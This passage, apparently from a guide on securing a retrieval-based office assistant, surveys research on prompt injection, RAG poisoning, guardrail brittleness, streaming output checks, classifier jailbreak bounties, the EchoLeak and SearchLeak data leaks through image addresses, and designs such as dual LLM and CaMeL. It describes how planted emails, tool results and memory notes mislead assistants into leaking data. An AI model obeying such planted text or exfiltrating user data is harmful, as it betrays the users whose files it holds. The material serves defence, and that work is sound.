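Permission-aware search takes more storage and can be slower. One approach is to build a separate index for each role, but *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) points out that this stores a copy of each vector for every role that can read it. If twenty roles could all read the same million passages, the firm would store twenty million vectors. The paper finds that searching one index and filtering the results afterwards is more efficient when a user may read most of the collection.

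The search depends on accurate labels. Liu and colleagues cite a defence that remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels were wrong, and an AI-driven role filter that did slightly worse than a simple fixed one. Checking that the user may read each passage may not be enough either. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that a model can combine harmless fragments into something the user shouldn't learn, and describes checking permissions again just before the text enters the prompt. Permissions also need repeated checks during a long conversation, because passages from an earlier turn stay in the sequence even if Priya has since left the project.

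### Insertion

At insertion, the application joins the passages to Priya's question, creating a new combination of text. One passage might say that the site visit takes place the day after the crane arrives, and another might give a false date for the crane. Neither contains an instruction or a wrong date for the visit, but together they lead the assistant to a wrong visit date. Insertion is the only point where a check can compare all the passages with one another and with the question. The check could detect two conflicting dates for the crane, but if the passages contain only the false date, there is no other date to compare it with.

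Many guardrails that could run in the retrieval pipeline are language models, and adding retrieved passages can change their verdicts even when the passages are harmless. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens with Meta's Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and with two general-purpose open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, prompted to act as guardrails.

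They took 6,795 harmful queries from seven public test sets and retrieved the five best-matching passages from English Wikipedia for each. Every guardrail judged each query once alone and once with the passages. The passages contained no attack, and a harmful query is just as harmful with an encyclopedia article attached, so the verdict should not change. The flip rate is the share of cases in which it does:

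flip rate = (number of queries with *g*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x* + passages)) / (number of queries)

Here *g* is the guardrail's verdict, safe or unsafe, on query *x*. To test the same models as output guardrails, the researchers collected 54,179 responses from eight language models. Each guardrail judged each response twice, once with the passages and once without.

On average, 10.9% of input verdicts and 8.4% of output verdicts flipped. Flip rates for individual guardrails ranged from 3% to 24% on inputs and from 5% to 15% on outputs. A guardrail with a low flip rate on inputs didn't necessarily have a low one on outputs. For example, the smaller gpt-oss model had the second-lowest rate on inputs and the highest on outputs.

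A low flip rate doesn't make a guardrail accurate, since one that called everything safe would never flip. She and colleagues therefore also checked the direction of the flips. On average, 72% of input flips turned a right verdict wrong, meaning the guardrail had recognised a harmful query but passed it once the passages were added. The responses had no correct labels, so the researchers judged 150 output flips by hand, 30 for each guardrail, and found that 64% had turned a right verdict wrong. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 72%.

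One passage was enough to cause most of the flips, and increasing the number to ten added few. But for Llama Guard 4, the share of input flips in the wrong direction rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten. Randomly chosen passages and passages found by a different search method also caused flips.

The guardrails also flipped about 14% of their input verdicts on 1,569 harmless queries chosen to look suspicious, but only a third of those flips were errors. Encyclopedia text seems to push guardrails towards "safe" verdicts, which makes them more accurate on harmless queries but less accurate on harmful ones.

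Neither of the two remedies that She et al. tested helped much. More reasoning lowered gpt-oss-120b's flip rate by only about 0.5 percentage points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs, and the smaller gpt-oss model often ran out of tokens before it reached a verdict. Telling the guardrail to ignore retrieved documents reduced flips in most cases, but for four of the five input guardrails, a larger share of the remaining flips changed a correct verdict to an incorrect one.

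Priya's firm can avoid some of this by checking her words before the application adds anything to them. An injection filter that needs both her request and the passage still has to read them together. The study tested guardrails against harmful content, not injections, so its percentages don't apply to such a filter. The firm can easily measure its own filter's flip rate because the calculation needs no labelled examples.

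### Retrieval can make the model less safe too

The assistant's own model reads the same passages, and they can affect its refusals. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five passages from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama 3 8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stayed very low.

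The obvious explanation is that Wikipedia supplied the harmful information. But only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained any, and Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of questions even when the passages were safe. With unsafe passages, the rate was 31.5%. Weighting the two rates by how often each kind of set occurred gives the overall figure:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%

Safe passages were so much more common that they accompanied 82% of the model's unsafe answers.

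An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use, such as turning a passage on how to counter climate change denial into a speech promoting denial. At other times it added information from its training, although its instructions were to use only the passages. An and colleagues suspect that summarising sources differs too much from the situations in which developers train models to refuse. They also found that a model can look safe because it is bad at the task. Gemma 7B's safety hardly changed with retrieval, but the model also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the passages.

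*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), a later test, supports only part of this account. It controlled which passages five small open models received. All five gave the most harmful answers when a passage contained the harmful information. When the passages were only on the same topic, three models gave harmful answers at roughly their usual rate or below it, a fourth model's rate rose slightly, and Qwen 2.5 7B's rose clearly. Random passages produced the safest answers, partly because the models replied that they lacked the information.

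Safe passages therefore make only some models less safe. Both studies used models that are now old or small, so a leading model of late 2026 may behave differently. Still, the results show why a firm can't rely on a safety test run without retrieval.

### Poisoned collections

An attacker who can add documents to a collection may try to change the assistant's answers by planting false information, which researchers call poisoning. A false date for the site visit, for example, arrives by the same route as a prompt injection. It isn't prompt injection because it contains no instructions, so a filter that looks for instructions will miss it.

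PoisonedRAG, an attack from 2024, needed only five planted passages per question to produce the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time, and later attacks needed only one. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences, and found that none of the defences gave robust protection. The attacks worked well on standard question sets but much less well on expanded versions of them.

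Some defences reject suspicious documents at intake, some remove or demote passages after the search, and some compare the answers that different passages support. Liu and colleagues found that 92% of the 118 papers in their survey reported an improvement, but only 11 tested against an attacker who could ask repeated questions and adjust to the replies.

A defence's good results may also depend on how researchers built the poisoned passages used to test it. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, examined 21 published evaluations of defences and found that at least 13 used passages with an artificial feature that made them easier to detect. When they removed that feature from PoisonedRAG's own passages, searches still returned 93% of them, but the share that one published filter missed rose from 19% to 76%. Twelve of the evaluations gave no false-positive rate for the threshold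 they used, so a firm couldn't tell how many good documents it would lose.

A defence can also cause wrong answers. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran the same questions with and without poison, and with and without each defence. In one set of 100 questions with a single poisoned passage, a defence called TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses and introduced it into 20 others. When they read the responses, they found that many of those that newly mentioned the false answer were rejecting it. TrustRAG had really prevented 16 errors and caused six, so it prevented ten more than it caused. Telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised the share of responses that endorsed the attacker's answer from 35% to 61%.

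The number of bad passages matters too. One detector in the same study caught 59 of 60 wrong answers when the prompt contained one poisoned passage, and none when it contained five. Defences that compare passages also fail when too many are false. If a program answers from each of five passages separately and takes the majority answer, it can withstand one false passage but not three. This method also struggles with questions that need facts from two passages at once. When Dahal and Xiong tested a defence of this general kind, it gave no net benefit on such questions, but it removed the attacker's answer from a net 22 in 100 responses to simpler ones.

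For Priya's firm, limiting who can write to the collection is a more reliable protection than any of these detectors. A majority vote helps only if the passages come from independent sources, which the program can determine from their origin labels but not from their text.

### Tool results

A tool result is also retrieved text, and anyone who can write to the tool's source could have altered it. Often the assistant needs only a small part of the result. It needs only a date to answer Tom, but a calendar tool might return the whole entry, including its description, attendees and comments. Each extra field gives someone another place to put an instruction.

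*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) proposes giving the assistant only the data its task requires. Before the tool runs, a language model lists the expected data, its format and the limits its values should satisfy. For the site visit, that might be one date in year-month-day format that is not in the past. When the result arrives, a model extracts the value that fits and discards everything else, so an instruction in the comments does not reach the assistant.

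This doesn't work when the assistant needs the full text, for example to summarise an email. In those cases, Yu and colleagues show the text to a model and check whether it responds with a tool call. If it does, the software either rejects the text or has a model remove the words that prompted the call.

In AgentDojo tests with three models, combining the two methods kept the average attack success rate below 1%, with a moderate loss of useful work. However, Yu and colleagues used only three fixed attacks, and the parser is itself a language model that reads the attacker's text. If a result already has separate fields, ordinary code can select the date without a model. Neither parser can verify that a correctly formatted date is true.

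Tom's email asks for a date, which might well prompt a search, so the check for long texts could remove the question Priya wants answered. It could also pass a text that distorts her summary without causing a tool call. Each check needs at least one more model call, which adds time and expense.

### Memory

Long-term memory works like a retrieval pipeline in which the model writes the documents. The software stores the model's notes after one session, searches them in a later one and inserts the matches into the prompt. Without a label, a note the model took from an outsider's email looks like any other note.

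*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) placed a single malicious instruction in a tool result and followed its effects through later sessions. All five memory systems it tested were susceptible, to different degrees. Sometimes a search returned the original note containing the instruction. At other times the assistant had acted on that note and stored a new one that repeated it, so deleting the original would not have been enough.

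Filtering what goes into memory protects it only partly. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), existing defences against prompt injection cover memory incompletely. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which filters accepted notes that became harmful only when a search returned them together, a weakness the intake scan shares.

Labelling notes by source works better. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested six models as back-office assistants over 60 simulated sessions, with 150 planted items per model. In one run, the models had no defence. In another, they saw labels showing whether each note came from the user or from outside. In a third, the software also enforced the labels, so a note from outside could not start an action unless the user confirmed it. The last two columns come from separate runs with no attacker.

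| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, labels shown | Attack success, labels enforced | Requests completed correctly without asking the user, no defence | The same, labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 86% |
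| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 86% |

Showing the labels was nearly enough for four of the six models, but a firm would have to test its own model to see whether the same was true of it. Enforcement worked for all six. The remaining 5% for Llama came from a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten, and it rose to 15% when the user approved half.

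With this defence, the software had to ask the user more questions. A supplier may really have changed its bank account, for example, but the software can't confirm that from the email. Each genuine fact from outside required one exchange with the user, after which the software stored it as the user's own statement. Motwani used simple planted texts that did not adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker might do better than the table suggests.

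Memory systems that merge notes on the same topic to save space also have to preserve the notes' labels. In the run that only showed labels, a merged note took the lowest trust and earliest expiry date of its parts. Facts that the user had already confirmed became untrusted and then disappeared, so some models had to ask for them again. Keeping trusted and untrusted notes apart avoided this. After an attack, the firm can remove everything that came from a malicious email only if each note still records which email it came from.

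## Check the output together with the input that produced it

Some malicious text will reach the model even if every note has a label, so the firm also has to catch what the model does with it. An output check examines the model's response before the application shows it to Priya or passes it to another program. This check can use evidence that isn't available to an input check, because the model has by then either followed the planted instruction or ignored it. Its weakness is that text may already have reached a screen by the time the check finishes.

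### Private data and fixed formats

The simplest output checks are ordinary code. A scanner for private data searches the answer for things like passwords, access keys and card numbers. Card issuers calculate the last digit of a card number from the others, so the scanner can ignore the nine in ten random strings of the right length that fail this test. An input filter can't do this job, because a card number may belong in the shared files and becomes a leak only when it appears in an answer to the wrong person. But the scanner is poor at finding anything that has no pattern, such as the price in a contract. It also can't determine from the answer alone who may see what, since the reply to Tom might properly include Priya's phone number.

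A fixed format leaves an attacker less room. If the application needs only a date, code can reject any output that isn't one. The software can also enforce the format while the model writes, by setting the probability of every token that would break it to zero and rescaling the others:

P′(*x*) = P(*x*) / (total probability of the allowed tokens)

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 60% to a token that begins a web address, 30% to "2" and 10% to "1". If only digits are allowed, the probabilities become 75% for "2" and 25% for "1". A planted instruction could still make the model write the wrong date, but not a link, even if nobody recognises the attack. A summary can't be restricted as tightly as a date, but the application can still limit it to paragraphs, headings and lists, and drop everything else.

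Whether a paragraph is misleading or dangerous depends on its meaning, so the firm needs a classifier to assess it. But Ball and colleagues' theorem on output filters implies that there may be some harm that no efficient classifier can detect.

### Checking text while it streams

Most assistants display an answer while the model is still writing it. If a classifier checks only the complete answer, Priya will have read most of the text before the check finishes, unless the application withholds the answer until then. *SentGuard* (2026) checks each sentence while the model writes the next one, and the application releases only text that has passed. It caught 90.5% of unsafe cases within two sentences, with a false-positive rate of 7.41%, at which Priya would lose about seven of every hundred harmless answers.

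Other checks classify every token. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) tested three of them on 813 unsafe answers. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the paper's own method caught 83.6% of them, with a median delay of five tokens. At 1%, its delay rose to about eight tokens, and a dedicated guard model's rose to 17. Such a delay does little damage when the output is abusive, but it can expose a whole password, which may fit in eight tokens.

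A streaming check also has to judge text without knowing how it will continue. *FreoStream* (2026) argues that this makes such checks block harmless text on sensitive subjects and miss some jailbreaks. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 answers, and two existing streaming checks tended to intervene before that token appeared. The paper suggests that they may react to keywords, as some of the input classifiers did.

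The firm must also decide whether the model should wait for the check. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that can run probes on a model's activations either way. An inline probe can stop the answer before the next token, but it delays the answer. A probe that runs alongside the model adds no delay, but some text may already have been sent by the time it flags a problem. The operator also has to choose beforehand whether to release or block the text if an inline probe takes too long.

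### Why separate checks leave a gap

An application might check prompts with one classifier and answers with another. Anthropic did this in its first Constitutional Classifiers, which it trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also required 23.7% more computation and made the model refuse another 0.38% of harmless queries.

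Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that harmful content could look harmless to each classifier alone, even when the prompt and answer together showed that it was harmful.

Better training of the two classifiers can't fully close this gap. Suppose a visitor to the building site might ask either "May I park in the yard?" or "May I go in before the safety inspection?" Both questions are reasonable, but the answer "Yes, go ahead" is fine for the first and dangerous for the second. A check on questions alone has to pass both, and a check on answers alone has to pass "Yes, go ahead", so the two checks let the dangerous combination through. Only a check on the question and answer together can block it without blocking something harmless.

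Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier. It first assesses the prompt alone. Then, as the model writes, it assesses each batch of new tokens together with the prompt and the answer so far. For this, they used their standard input classifier on the whole exchange, without special training.

To compare the systems, Anthropic offered outside testers bounties for universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most questions in a field. The test used eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a "high-risk" failure if it got more than five of them answered in at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. The separate checks had 13 such failures in 695,000 test queries. The exchange classifier had two in 226,000, less than half the rate, but used about 50% more compute.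 Four of the 13 attacks on the separate checks worked on all eight questions, and testers reported that these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

These counts are small. If the two systems had the same failure rate, the exchange classifier would still account for two or fewer of the 15 failures about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the separate checks and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this difference mattered much, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

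The difference in model size may matter more. The old system checked answers with a smaller model than the one it used for prompts, while the exchange classifier used the larger model for both. Some of the improvement could therefore come from checking answers with a more capable model, rather than from showing it the prompt as well. The study did not test two large, separate classifiers, a comparison that would show how much model size contributed.

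### Making the joint check cheap

Few operators would pay 50% more for a check that almost never finds anything. To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues first used a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a better classifier, as in the earlier example of a mail filter backed by a slower judge.

The cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the better one, which had to examine only around 10% of traffic. Relative to running the better classifier on everything, the cost is

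1/3 + 1/10 ≈ 0.43

The cascade alone saves a little over half the compute. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier, but much of that reduction came from newer classifiers and more efficient software.

The lightweight classifier accounted for most of the remaining computation, so the researchers replaced it with a linear probe, the kind of detector described earlier that computes a score from activations the model has already produced. They estimate that a probe on all the layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate model.

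Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is awkward. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but two answers can share a harmless opening and then diverge, one into dangerous detail. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this in two steps. First they averaged the probe's raw score *z* over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't condemn an answer:

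*z̄ₜ* = (*zₜ* + *zₜ₋₁* + … + *zₜ₋₁₅*) / 16

Then they weighted the training penalty at each position in proportion to exp(*z̄ₜ*), so a position with an average score of 2 counts about 150 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening of an exchange labelled harmful a low score at almost no penalty. It receives a heavy penalty for a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange, which is appropriate because a single flag ends the answer when the probe is in use.

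In the final system the probe screens everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The verdict on those exchanges combines the two scores:

*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier)

The combination worked better than either part alone in tests on stored jailbreaks. The probe's scores also agreed less with the separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe therefore probably detects something that the classifiers miss. The table compares the four systems.

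| System | High-risk failures | Test queries | Failures per 100,000 queries | Computing cost (separate checks = 100) | Production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-step cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

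The final system uses about a fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates this at roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic compares this with the 0.38% reported for its first classifiers, but the researchers' own version of that older design flagged only 0.073%, so the like-for-like improvement is much smaller.

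Together, the three systems that check both sides of an exchange failed eight times in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the separate checks, a result this favourable would occur less than 5% of the time. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison, though Anthropic had by then changed the rewards, half of the questions and the classifiers. The table also omits the universal jailbreaks that expert testers outside the bounty programme found for the cascade, using considerable effort and automated tools.

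The two-step design is also used outside Anthropic. *PGuard* (2026), a guardrail for models that accept images as well as text, scores every token using little compute and can send flagged content to a slower model that reasons about it.

### From jailbreaks to injection

Anthropic's study concerns jailbreaks, so applying its findings to prompt injection is an inference. In a jailbreak, the attacker writes the prompt, which the exchange classifier receives. In Priya's case, the prompt is innocent and the attack is in an email, so a joint check needs her request, the fetched text and the output. The check also has to assess whether Priya wanted to send the message, because a message with a contract attached is proper if she did, while detailed instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them.

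*AgentWatcher* (2026) uses a monitoring model to check for prompt injection by reading the response together with the user's task. The model is instructed to treat the response as evidence of injection if it isn't a valid answer to that task or if it performs extra tasks. Such a monitor could notice that a request for a summary had produced an email with contracts attached. A slanted summary would be harder to catch because it is still a summary.

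*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026), a study of signals inside the model, gives some support for checking what an injection has done as well as whether one is present. It compared five detectors on two open models, using 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless texts for each model, and reported results separately for attacks that the model followed and attacks that it didn't. PIShield, which learns to distinguish injected prompts from clean ones, had an AUROC of 0.90 on failed attacks against the Qwen model but only 0.64 on successful ones. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention has moved away from the user's instruction, had the opposite pattern, scoring 0.69 on failed attacks and 0.95 on successful ones.

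PIShield was thus weakest on the attacks a firm most needs to stop. Gupta and Tembey suggest that signals closer to the point where the model forms its response carry more information about whether an attack has worked. Yet the only one of the five methods that used tokens from the response itself also did worse on successful attacks, and on the Gemma model it was barely better than guessing. It looks for concepts related to attacks, which may be the wrong thing to measure because the model may not represent any when an attack succeeds.

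*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for linking checks against injection. The system it describes screens the user's message, marks retrieved text as having less authority than the operator's rules, and audits the answer. If the screen finds something odd, it passes a flag to the audit. On 5,080 harmless and malicious samples, the full system cut the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%, while the best single check cut it to 38.6%. The system typically added 61 milliseconds. It wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless samples, which is too many for Priya's firm to use it to block mail without a further check. The three models it protected, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, are old, and comparing three checks with one doesn't show how much the shared flag contributed.

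### EchoLeak

The firm's fourth rule is that nothing the assistant displays may load outside content. This guards against leaks through image addresses, which a browser requests without the user clicking anything. Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make such a leak less likely, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Microsoft says it designs its products so that even a successful injection should do no harm, and that it blocks known ways of getting data out.

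A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how much the details matter. Copilot is an office assistant much like Priya's, with access to a user's mail and files. In January 2025 the security company Aim Labs reported privately that one email from an outsider could make Copilot leak internal data when the user later asked it a question. The user didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, called EchoLeak, on its own servers in May, and Aim Labs disclosed it on 11 June. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

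Copilot had several safeguards against this kind of attack. A filter checked incoming text for injections, another program removed outside links from answers, and the browser loaded images only from a list of allowed domains, but the attack got past all of them. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reviews the case and proposes many repairs. The table lists those that best fit each safeguard.

| Safeguard that failed | What it was for | Repair |
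|---|---|---|
| Injection filter | Recognising planted instructions in incoming text | Keep the filter as one layer, but leave outside mail out of answers about internal files unless the user asks for it |
| Link removal | Taking outside links out of the answer | Allow only a small set of harmless formatting and approved addresses, and drop everything else |
| List of allowed domains | Stopping the browser from loading images from other sites | Allow only the addresses the application needs, and send permitted requests through a proxy that restricts where they can go |

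The repairs to link removal and the domain list replace a search for bad items with a short list of permitted ones. A program that permits only paragraphs and lists doesn't have to recognise every form a link can take, so it can discard forms its developers never thought of. The repair to the filter reduces usefulness, because Priya might ask when the site visit is, and the only correct date might be in Tom's latest email.

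Reddy and Gujral worked from public information and ran no experiments, so their assessment of the fixes is theoretical. They expect that either strict limits on what the browser may load or human review would stop the automatic leak, but that keeping outside text separate in the prompt would not be enough by itself.

Each safeguard in Copilot had only part of the evidence. The filter had the email, the link remover had the answer, and the browser had the image's address. Identifying the leak would have required determining that the address contained something from the user's files.

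### When the clean-up comes too late

A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis found a related weakness in Copilot's enterprise search, called SearchLeak, which required the user to click one link. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that Copilot made its output harmless only after the model had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image. The list of allowed domains also failed again. Microsoft fixed the flaw in June 2026 and found no sign of malicious use. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) records another leak that Varonis found and Microsoft patched in August.

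SearchLeak's output check might have passed any test that gave it a finished answer. The firm has to test the complete application, with text streaming into a real browser. Cunningham and colleagues similarly found that faults in the surrounding software acted as jailbreaks, however good the classifier was.

The surest remedy is for the application never to load outside images. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) says that Gemini doesn't display them, so EchoLeak's automatic leak doesn't apply to it. Priya would lose little, since a summary of her mail rarely needs outside images. Gemini also removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service flags as suspicious, which protects users who might click on them. The service has to recognise an address as bad, so it can miss new ones. Gavish points out that Google can change its rules for links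 with a simple configuration update, which is much quicker than retraining a model.

Controlling Priya's own screen isn't enough if the assistant's words also appear elsewhere. Willison (2024) described this problem in chat programs such as Slack, which load a preview of any posted link. If a chatbot posts a link with data in its address, loading the preview can send out that data before anyone clicks. The programmer can switch off previews for the chatbot's messages.

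### Deciding which addresses are safe

Some assistants have to open outside addresses because their job is to read the web. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why restricting them to a list of trusted sites isn't enough. Many trusted sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a check on the first domain may not cover the real destination. A strict list also produces frequent warnings, and people learn to click through them.

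OpenAI instead checks the exact address. It keeps an index of public web addresses, compiled by a program that has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If the address is in the index, the agent may load it automatically, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain Priya's data. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site or the user gets a warning that the address may contain information from the conversation. The rule covers only leaks through the address, so the page may still contain false information or a planted instruction.

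A related safeguard in Claude had a gap. Its tool for fetching web pages would open only exact addresses that the user had typed or its search tool had returned, except that it could also follow links in pages it had already fetched. The rule was sound for addresses from the user, but whoever writes a page chooses the links in it. The researcher Ayush Paul showed that this exception could leak a user's name, home city and employer. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic closed the gap by removing the exception.

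OpenAI also has a joint check for cases where an injection has already manipulated the model. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a mechanism called Safe Url, which is meant to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. The software then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. If it asked for confirmation, Priya would see the text of the contract before it was sent, but she would still have to notice that she had never asked to send it.

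## Limit what the agent can do, whatever the text says

Safe Url helps only when it detects that private information is about to leave. Designers can instead assume that an attacker will sometimes mislead the model, and use ordinary code to restrict what the model can do. Then, even if the fifth email misled the model completely, it could not get a contract out of the firm. Such code doesn't have to detect an attack, so rewording the attack doesn't change what the code permits. The restrictions make the agent less useful, because they also block some things that Priya wants done.

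### Least privilege

Least privilege, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, means giving a program only the access its job requires. Priya's assistant has to read her mail, search the project folders and send short replies. It doesn't have to delete mail, change who can open a file or read the payroll folder, even if Priya can do all three. If the firm gives the assistant its own account without those rights, the file system will refuse a request for the payroll folder, whatever led the model to make it.

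An account with fixed permissions has to cover every job, so it allows more than most jobs need. Summarising mail, for instance, doesn't require a tool for sending it. Tool Filter, a defence supplied with AgentDojo, has a language model read the user's request before anything else and switch off the tools the request doesn't seem to need. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) report that Tool Filter cut successful injections against GPT-4o from 152 to 20. An attacker can still misuse any tool the task needs.

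David C's rule adjusts access during the task, so that a model reading someone's text should drop to that person's privileges. An assistant that had read a stranger's email could still send Priya a message, since the stranger could do that himself. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue for a stricter principle, that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

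Both rules are awkward for a single model because it loses its access as soon as it reads an email. If the firm splits the assistant into two models and only one reads email, the other can keep Priya's privileges.

### A planner that never reads the mail

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed such a split. A planner receives Priya's request and can call tools, while a reader with no tools processes untrusted text. When the reader summarises an email, the software stores the summary and gives the planner only a name for it, such as "email-summary-1". The planner can then have the software display the summary without receiving its text.

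Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list this design as one of six patterns. They consider plan-then-execute, dual LLM and code-then-execute suitable for an email and calendar assistant.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Nothing, if it arrives in a result, but the model can't summarise mail either |
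| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | Change the wording of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no, which the software then combines | Get its own document counted wrongly |
| Dual LLM | A planner with tools handles outside text only by name, and a reader without tools processes it | Supply a false value, such as a wrong address |
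| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and readers | Change the wording of a planned message |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Act through text fetched later, since this pattern targets injections in the prompt |

A planner that receives nothing from its readers can't adapt to what they find. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this separation a little. Separate workers read the tool results, and ordinary code passes a worker's answer to the main agent only if it fits a set format. Keeping the original text from the main agent matters because the agent would otherwise reread it at every later step. In undefended four-step tasks, injections that arrived in the first step succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% in the second and 5.9% in the third. On AgentDojo, isolation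 alone held the attack success rate to 2.19%, and extra checks lowered it to 0.78%.

The dual LLM has a weakness that Willison missed. Suppose Priya asks the assistant to send Tom a drawing and says his address is in the meeting notes. The planner can't read the notes, so it gets the address from the reader. Anyone who can edit the notes could make the reader return a different address, and the planner would send the drawing there even though it never read the attacker's text.

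### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), deals with this by recording where every value came from. The planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program line by line and checks each tool call against a policy (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

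For Priya's request about her new mail, the program might look like this:

```
for email in get_new_mail():
    show(reader("Summarise this", email.body))
    asks = reader("Does it ask when the site visit is?", email.body, yes_or_no)
    if asks:
        plan = search_files("site visit date")
        date = reader("Find the date of the visit", plan, date_only)
        send_mail(to=email.sender, text="The site visit is on " + date)
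```

The planner wrote all of this code before anyone opened an email. As the interpreter runs the code, it labels every value with its source and permitted readers. A value made from others inherits their labels. When the loop reaches Tom's email, the labels are as follows.

| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Body of the email | Tom, an outsider | Priya and Tom |
| Sender's address | The mail server's verified record | Priya and Tom |
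| Answer to "does it ask?" | Tom's text, through the reader | Priya and Tom |
| Date | The project plan, through the reader | Everyone with access to the plan, including Tom |

Suppose the firm's policy for sending mail has two conditions. The address must come from Priya or from the mail server's record, and every recipient must be allowed to read everything in the message. Tom's reply meets both, so the interpreter sends it.

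When the loop reaches the fifth email, the demand for contracts goes only to the reader, which can't fetch anything, and no line of the program fetches contracts. The email could mislead the reader into answering "yes" to the question about the site visit. The interpreter would then prepare to send the stranger the date, find that he isn't among the plan's permitted readers, and refuse the call or ask Priya. The policy also protects the drawing, because an address that the reader took from the meeting notes would carry the notes' label and fail the first condition.

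A supplier without an account who really wanted the date would get the same refusal as the attacker, although Priya had said "anyone".

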